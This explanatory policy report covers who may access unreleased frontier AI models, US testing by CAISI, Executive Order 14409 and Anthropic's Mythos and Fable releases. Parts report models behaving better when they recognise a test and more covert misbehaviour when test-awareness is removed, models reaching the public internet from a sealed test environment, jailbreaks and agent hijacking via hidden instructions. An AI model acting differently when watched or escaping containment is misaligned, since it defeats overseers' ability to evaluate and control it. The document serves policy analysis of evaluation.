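# Government control over who may access unreleased frontier AI models

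## Who could test unreleased models before governments stepped in

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before putting a new model on general sale, they usually let some outsiders use it, which is called pre-release access. This may be a week of testing by a safety organisation just before launch, or a limited preview in which chosen customers use the model for months.

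For years, AI companies alone decided who could test their unreleased models. Governments have tested such models themselves since 2024. In 2026 the United States government also asked to see models before anyone else, influenced which customers got early access, and on one occasion barred all foreigners from access.

### Who wants early access, and why before release

Two government bodies do most of the official testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian office in the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from 2023 and works under voluntary arrangements with developers. Both want to learn how much a model could help a hacker or a weapons maker while the developer can still strengthen its safeguards. They also know things that companies do not, and a company can hardly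 check whether its model reveals a weapons secret that none of its staff are allowed to know. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, accepts that outside testing may help most in classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or the expertise.

Government testers can also be good at finding flaws in a model's safeguards. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report flaws. In more than 1,000 hours of work, they found no "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats all of a model's safeguards. Anthropic reported that UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing window.

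External evaluators belong to neither the developer nor the state. METR, for example, measures how long and complex a task a model can complete by itself, and Apollo Research looks for deception. Such evaluators offer assurance to people who have no reason to take a company's word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains why the timing of their access matters. Once a model is on sale, outsiders test it through safeguards that can hide its capabilities and usage limits that may allow too few trials. If they find something dangerous then, the public already has the model.

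Academics have the weakest claim to early access when a model will go on sale a few weeks later, because most of their research can wait until then. Their claim is much stronger if the company never releases the model or releases it only with heavy filters.

Cyber defenders, who find and fix flaws in their own software, want access before the general release so they have time to patch, since a model that discovers vulnerabilities is as useful to attackers as it is to them. Customers want to use the model in their own work. The payments company Stripe tried Fable 5 before launch and reported that it reworked a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job Stripe estimated would take a whole team over two months. This was pre-release access, though not a safety test, and government approval would later apply to customers as well as testers.

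### How deep the access goes

Testers of the same unreleased model can see very different things, depending on how much access they have. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access, which they call black-box, grey-box and white-box, as well as no access before release.

With black-box access, the tester sends questions to the model and reads its answers. Any paying user has this basic access, but a developer can give testers more. It can supply a "helpful-only" version, which answers harmful requests that the finished product would refuse. It can also switch off the filters around the model or show the raw reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. These additions matter because a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, since the model may have the skill and refuse to use it.

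Sampling answers one at a time also misses rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it ((1 − 1/10,000)^1,000). A product with millions of users would give that answer every day.

Grey-box access avoids part of this problem. The tester sees some of the model's internal quantities, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. The tester can then calculate the odds of a given answer instead of sampling responses until it appears. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own data. A little fine-tuning may bring out abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove.

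White-box access lets a tester examine the whole model. The tester can read and change its activations (the internal states it produces while processing text), examine the gradients that training uses to adjust it, and inspect the filters separately. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted this kind of access on a closed model.

Developers have reasons to limit outside testers' access. A tester with log-probabilities can infer details of a model's architecture, and one with activations and gradients might, in the worst case, reconstruct parts of the model. A list of successful jailbreaks is dangerous if it leaks. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having testers work on site, though they concede that such safeguards take staff time that a company may not have.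 Deep access is also of little use without enough time to test. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Depth of access matters partly because some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, and a tester who sees only answers cannot tell whether a model would behave as well outside the test. When Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of the 2026 disputes, signs that the model took its situation for a test appeared in its written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%. Anthropic's staff then examined its activations and found a rate of 6.5%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). They used probes built by comparing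 the model's internal states on contrasting sets of prompts. A probe can misread an internal state, so the second figure is an estimate, but an outsider with only the reasoning trace would probably have missed most of the cases.

Recognising a test also changes how models behave. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 as it worked. Deleting passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo's business is testing models and it wants deeper access, so it has a stake in the argument, but the Mythos figures come from Anthropic.

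### Access by permission of the developer

Companies were limiting early access to their models long before governments asked them to. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners, a precedent that the British defence think tank RUSI describes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR later cautioned against overstating this work. It wrote that it had worked under non-disclosure agreements with no right to share its findings with outsiders, and that nobody had formally expected the results to inform the decision to release. For about a year afterwards METR appears to have had no special access to new models.

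Access widened in December 2024, when OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early use of its next models (*Early access for safety testing*). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published a year later, includes excerpts from the contracts that its outside testers sign, which are the clearest public record of the terms.

Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and may publish only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract are confidential. The definition covers individual snapshots of a model, so the outputs of a test version that is never released can stay confidential after another version is released. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By default, testers get a version close to the public one, and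 OpenAI adds helpful-only versions or internal information when the evaluation requires it. OpenAI offers to pay all assessors regardless of their findings, and some decline.

Under these terms, groups testing GPT-5 for biological and cyber risks had access to versions with and without safeguards, and METR and the security firm Irregular published their own reports after OpenAI's review. The voluntary system reached its high point in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with their raw reasoning, for the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

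Still, the company being tested chose its evaluators and decided how much they could see. It could decline to invite them back, which gave them some reason to be lenient. It could also withhold approval for publication, and the evaluators could not delay a launch. Outsiders could seldom tell how thorough a test had been. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed pre-deployment testing among the areas where the public lacks information, and recommended legal protection for third-party evaluators. RUSI found that even some security researchers in the companies' access programmes did not know exactly what kind of access they had.

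Some of this caution was reasonable, because outside testers can cause accidents. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had misconfigured a test environment meant to be sealed off, and that models had reached the public internet from it.

Before governments stepped in, evaluators and academics needed a company's permission to test its unreleased models, and the company could refuse without giving a reason. Government control should be compared with that arrangement, since outside testers never had a right of access that a government could take away.

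### Mythos, Fable and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview brought governments into the question of who else gets access to an unreleased model. On 24 February 2026 the company opened an early version to its own staff, after a 24-hour internal review to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. The model proved able to find and exploit, without help, "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown even to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, that it was withholding Mythos Preview from general release largely because of these capabilities, although its own safety policy had not required this. Both that decision and the choice of who would get the model instead were voluntary.

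On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an early-access programme of the same name for defenders. The launch partners were mostly large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom), along with two security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

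There was a strong case for a head start because Mythos Preview had found serious, long-missed flaws in widely used software. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. But the partners' terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work, and no university was among the launch partners. Anthropic separately gave the model to external testers, including government organisations that it did not name in its summary of the testing.

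On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two successors that share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5. When its filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy its abilities into a rival model, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which has the cyber filters lifted, went to existing users of Mythos Preview, with wider access to follow "in consultation with the US government". Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company had grown more confident in its guardrails (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

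The pairing makes "unreleased" harder to define. Since June 2026 the public has been able to use the model with cyber filters, but only vetted partners have been able to use it without them. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions, with Fable 5.1 on general sale and Mythos 5.1 not, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a new programme with three tiers of access. A researcher who wants to measure what the model can do at full strength needs the version without the filters.

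### Four things a government can do

The US government tests models through CAISI, under agreements with developers. The Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the list in May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Government testing doesn't prevent METR or a university from examining the same model in the same week.

A government can insist on testing a model first, which delays access for everyone else. Under Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily show the US government their most cyber-capable models before any "trusted partner" receives them; a classified threshold determines which models qualify. Testing first need not include the power to block a release, and Axios noted that some officials had wanted early access without that power. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold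 new models from UK AISI for the time being. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

Approving the other users goes further, because officials then decide instead of the developer. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the administration was deciding which companies could have the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

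A government can forbid access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary used export-control powers to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because it saw no straightforward way to comply otherwise.

The 12 June order had the legal force of a command, while the September message about British testers was a request. The White House had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

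### The cases by date

| Date | What happened | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages and shares it with chosen partners | Developer decides |
| First half of 2023 | METR tests GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements | Developer decides |
| August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute, later CAISI, signs agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Government tests |
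| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview and starts Project Glasswing | Developer decides |
| 5 May 2026 | The Commerce Department announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Government tests |
| 2 June 2026 | The White House publishes Executive Order 14409 | Government tests first, voluntary on paper |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted partners | Developer decides, in consultation with government |
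| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic suspends them for everyone and later restores them | Government forbids access |
| July 2026 | CNBC reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and is choosing who gets new models | Government approves users, which the White House disputes |
| 25 September 2026 | News reports describe a White House request to keep new models from UK AISI until a US review | Government tests first |
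| 11 October 2026 | The Telegraph reports that the administration has reversed that request | Government gives up first place over Britain |

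## The US testing centre: agreements with five developers and an end to public reports

CAISI has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It published a few of its findings before the White House told it to stop in June 2026.

### Five agreements

The Commerce Department created the office in November 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Both companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the agreements did not provide for public transparency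 about the tests. If so, public reports were voluntary, and officials could stop publishing them without breaking a commitment.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the June 2025 renaming as a break with the past, saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). But he also told the office to evaluate commercial AI systems and ensure they met national security standards. Testing continued much as before, although many people had expected the office to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI development, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted.

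The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and said CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continued under updated memoranda of understanding.

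NIST did not specify how the terms had changed. It said the agreements were meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition. The announcement did not mention an agreement with Meta. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

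### How CAISI tests a model

An evaluation starts when the developer gives CAISI access to a model, often before the public can use it. NIST says developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

CAISI's published tests removed only one of the two layers of safeguards on AI models. System-level safeguards are filters around the model that block a request or an answer. Model-level safeguards are a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests. In the capability tests for its July 2026 report on a Chinese model, CAISI used comparison models from the US that had their filters switched off but their trained refusals intact. A model that refused part of a task would therefore have scored below its true ability.

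The evaluators then test the model in several areas of risk. In cyber tests, the model tries to exploit flaws in real software or break into a simulated company network. In biology tests, the evaluators ask sensitive questions to see how readily and fully the model answers. In agent hijacking tests, they check whether instructions hidden in an email or document can trick an AI agent into working for an attacker. For chemistry, the data company Scale published the DualChem benchmark in October 2026 through a partnership with the centre, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported.

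Some of this work takes place on classified systems, as the agreements allow, because a realistic test of weapons knowledge may contain secrets. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

After testing a model, CAISI can tell the developer what it found, and the developer can strengthen the model before launch. No law requires the developer to do so, or other parts of the government to consider the findings. Transformer reported that CAISI appeared to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the export-control order of June 2026, and that its results had little influence on the decision.

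By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST did not name the models or say how long each test took or what resulted. The figure appears to include tests done after release, so it is a poor guide to how closely CAISI examines a new model before launch.

### A small office without a permanent head

CAISI's regular allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund to be spent over two years. UK AISI still had almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff.

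The staff it has are well regarded, and include Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment. Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. By November CAISI still had no permanent director and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

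The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June 2026, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do similar work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

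### What the public could read: the report on GLM-5.2

CAISI's best-known reports since the renaming had examined Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. In the spring of 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

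CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how detailed such a report can be. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. CAISI ran the model on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's online service. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up properly. It then ran nine capability tests and compared the scores with those of other models.

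Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the hardest cyber test, ExploitBench. It uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to 16 flags per vulnerability, for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The score is the percentage of available flags that the model earns.

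| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks on V8 | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
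| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 roughly kept pace with the American models on GPQA, a public set of science questions, but fell far behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Because PortBench is private, no developer can have trained a model on its answers. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On its own software test, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6, which a company choosing a model could not have learned from Z.ai.

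CAISI combined the tests using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from all the results together, so it can compare models that took different tests. On CAISI's scale, a lead of d points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(d/400). If one model solves half of the tasks at some level of difficulty, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91% of them. GLM-5.2 matched the overall score of GPT-5.2, a model about six months older, and matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in cyber skills.

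The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when they used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI had it build exploits step by step as an agent in ten ExploitBench tasks. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the comparison, but less often than the other Chinese models.

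CAISI acknowledges several limits in the report. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The jailbreaks used only prompts, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be. Mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because prompts, tools and computing budgets differ.

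### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The order shifted the lead on frontier cyber testing towards the National Security Agency (NSA). The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

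The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston gave no reason for it. She told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Rivalry between agencies may also have contributed, since some officials believed the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

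Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported a role for the NSA and took the risk of foreign theft and sabotage seriously. But he argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

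### Publication since June

Reports on Chinese models soon reappeared. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, a month after the Journal's story, but it cites a stock-market value from 17 July, so the public version must date from then or later.

On 23 July CAISI and UK AISI published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after Moonshot AI released the model and before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, which the most capable models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten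 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

The centre has also continued to publish on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

The Associated Press nevertheless reported on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, that is too strong, given the two July reports, but it suggests that the centre again stopped publishing model assessments after the summer, well past 1 August, the executive order's deadline for the framework. ABC News reported that members of Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped.

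So the pause was only partial, but almost none of the centre's work on unreleased American models has been public since June. Little of it was public before then either.

### The case for secrecy and its cost

A detailed report on a powerful model could help an attacker by revealing which model is best at breaking into a particular kind of system, or which trick gets past the model's filters. Publishing good biology test questions would show people what to ask. Developers might also share less if they expected the government to publish details of their unfinished models.

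These are good reasons to withhold parts of a report, and CAISI already did so by keeping its biology questions and several of its tests private. An attacker gains little from knowing that a model scored 57.2% on ExploitBench. The published reports also seem inconsistent with a fear of guiding attackers. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI gave hacking scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. CAISI also reported that a model readers could download would help build exploits without ever refusing.

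One can defend treating the two kinds of model differently. If CAISI finds a flaw in a closed American model, the developer can repair it while the testers keep quiet. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so a public warning to defenders may be the best remedy left. But this only justifies delaying publication until the developer has made the repair, as is usual for flaws in ordinary software.

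Without public reports, nobody outside CAISI can check its work. CAISI's first report listed GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench as 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the Kimi K3 report listed the same model's score on the same test as 24% and did not explain the difference. The gap is small and may have a harmless explanation, such as a different setting, but outsiders can ask about it only because both scores are public.

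Transformer noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported its findings in confidence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more money and influence. Without public reports, outsiders will struggle to tell which side is right.

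Jake Taylor, who set up the centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants verification against safety tests that are "public and interpretable". Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI capabilities are growing quickly while the capacity to check them is not. Secret tests widen that gap for everyone outside government. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a company may also be able to advertise that its model completed a government review. Its customers would have no way of knowing what the review involved.

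De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government should classify specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She proposes that it publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. She also proposes unclassified summaries for Congress and prompt public notice, with reasons, whenever a review leads to a restriction. There is a precedent in export controls, where for decades the government published the encryption strengths and computer speeds that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret.

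Judging by CAISI's own reports, a redacted summary could also include the model version, which safeguards were off, how many days the testers had, and which public benchmarks they used. It could give scores as ranges and include whether the developer had fixed the serious problems before launch. The Kimi K3 report already partly resembled such a summary, since its written findings gave the American results mostly as averages and did not name the models.

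The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did so despite an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents.

A redacted summary would show outsiders that a test took place, how thorough it was and what the result was. They would have to repeat the test to check that result. Any well-equipped university can do this with GLM-5.2, because its weights are public, but repeating a test on an unreleased American model requires permission.

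## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials until 1 August to write the detailed rules for its voluntary reviews. They met the deadline but did not publish the rules, so the public knows only what is in the three-page order and what people at White House briefings told reporters.

### The text of section 3

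The official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on unreleased models, gave officials two tasks.

Executive Order 14409 called for a classified set of tests for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic spying and codebreaking agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests cover only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the order.

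The other task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners. The stated purposes of the partners' early access are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not mention independent safety testing.

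Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But the disclaimer covers only section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department was therefore free to use export controls against two Anthropic models ten days later. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer that felt forced into a review could not sue based on the disclaimer.

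### When the 30 days run

The order counts the 30 days back from the day trusted partners receive the model, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Many reports are less precise about the timing. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the 30 days as coming before a model's public release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* was closer, placing them before "any wider release".

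The difference can amount to months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners on 7 April 2026. If the order had been in force, the government could have had the model from 8 March. The public could not buy a model of that class until Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, 93 days after 8 March.

It is also unclear when outside testers would get access. If METR or a university counts as a trusted partner, it is expected under the order to get access after the government. Otherwise, nothing in section 3 stops the developer from inviting it on the first day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same uncertainty about foreign governments.

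An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump dropped that draft in May, after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described the draft's testing as mandatory and reported weeks of conflict inside the White House before Trump signed the weaker version without ceremony. Counted in the same way, a 90-day window for Mythos Preview would have opened on 7 January, almost seven weeks before Anthropic let its own staff use an early version, so a review that long would have meant testing unfinished models or delaying the release of finished ones.

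### Security agencies in the lead

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work under section 3. CISA helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks and is separate from CAISI. The three bodies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent body. But NIST is not among the officials whom the order requires the NSA's director to consult on the threshold. CAISI has no formal say in which models the government reviews, despite its experience of testing.

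It makes sense to involve the NSA because its staff know from their own operations what a serious hacking capability looks like, and they can test models against methods that no civilian office is allowed to see. But the NSA belongs to a department that wants to use these models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service also warned that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

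Public scrutiny is also harder. CAISI had at least published some reports, but the NSA doesn't usually publish similar ones. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

### A finished framework that nobody may read

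On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, and observers had expected the framework to be published. The official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

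The next day officials briefed companies including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia at the White House. Forlini's sources said "a variety of smaller companies" also attended, while Nolan's source described only a handful of firms. Other companies, allied governments and researchers had to rely on leaks. Officials also told the firms that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the document private.

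People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. They store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it.

Officials reportedly asked for models as close as possible to their public release. Testing a nearly finished model tells them more about what customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix a problem. Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30 days. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, who could then barely use their newest model while the government examined it. If so, the framework also restricts how companies use unreleased models internally, which the order does not discuss.

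### Smaller developers and open models

Smaller companies objected partly because they could not tell whether the rules applied to them. Industry sources complained to Semafor that a developer can hardly volunteer for a framework it has not seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) made the same point about competition and reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked for the framework to be published.

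They also feared that customers would prefer models the government had reviewed. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced models. Those companies would have no review to advertise, but they would also avoid the delay, so the framework does not simply favour the largest developers.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios reported that the framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. At the briefing, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, The Daily Signal reported.

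The exemption is partly practical, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI would be unlikely to send unreleased models to the NSA. It also spares American developers of open models, who are mostly trying to catch up. But it is hard to defend on security grounds, because early review matters most for models that developers cannot withdraw after release. If open models stay only months behind closed ones, as GLM-5.2 was in CAISI's tests, they will soon have the capabilities that bring closed models under review.

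### Where the framework stands in December 2026

The order remains in force, but the framework remains unpublished. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. No official text had appeared by early December. A voluntary safety accord that Trump reached with leading AI companies in September did not replace the framework.

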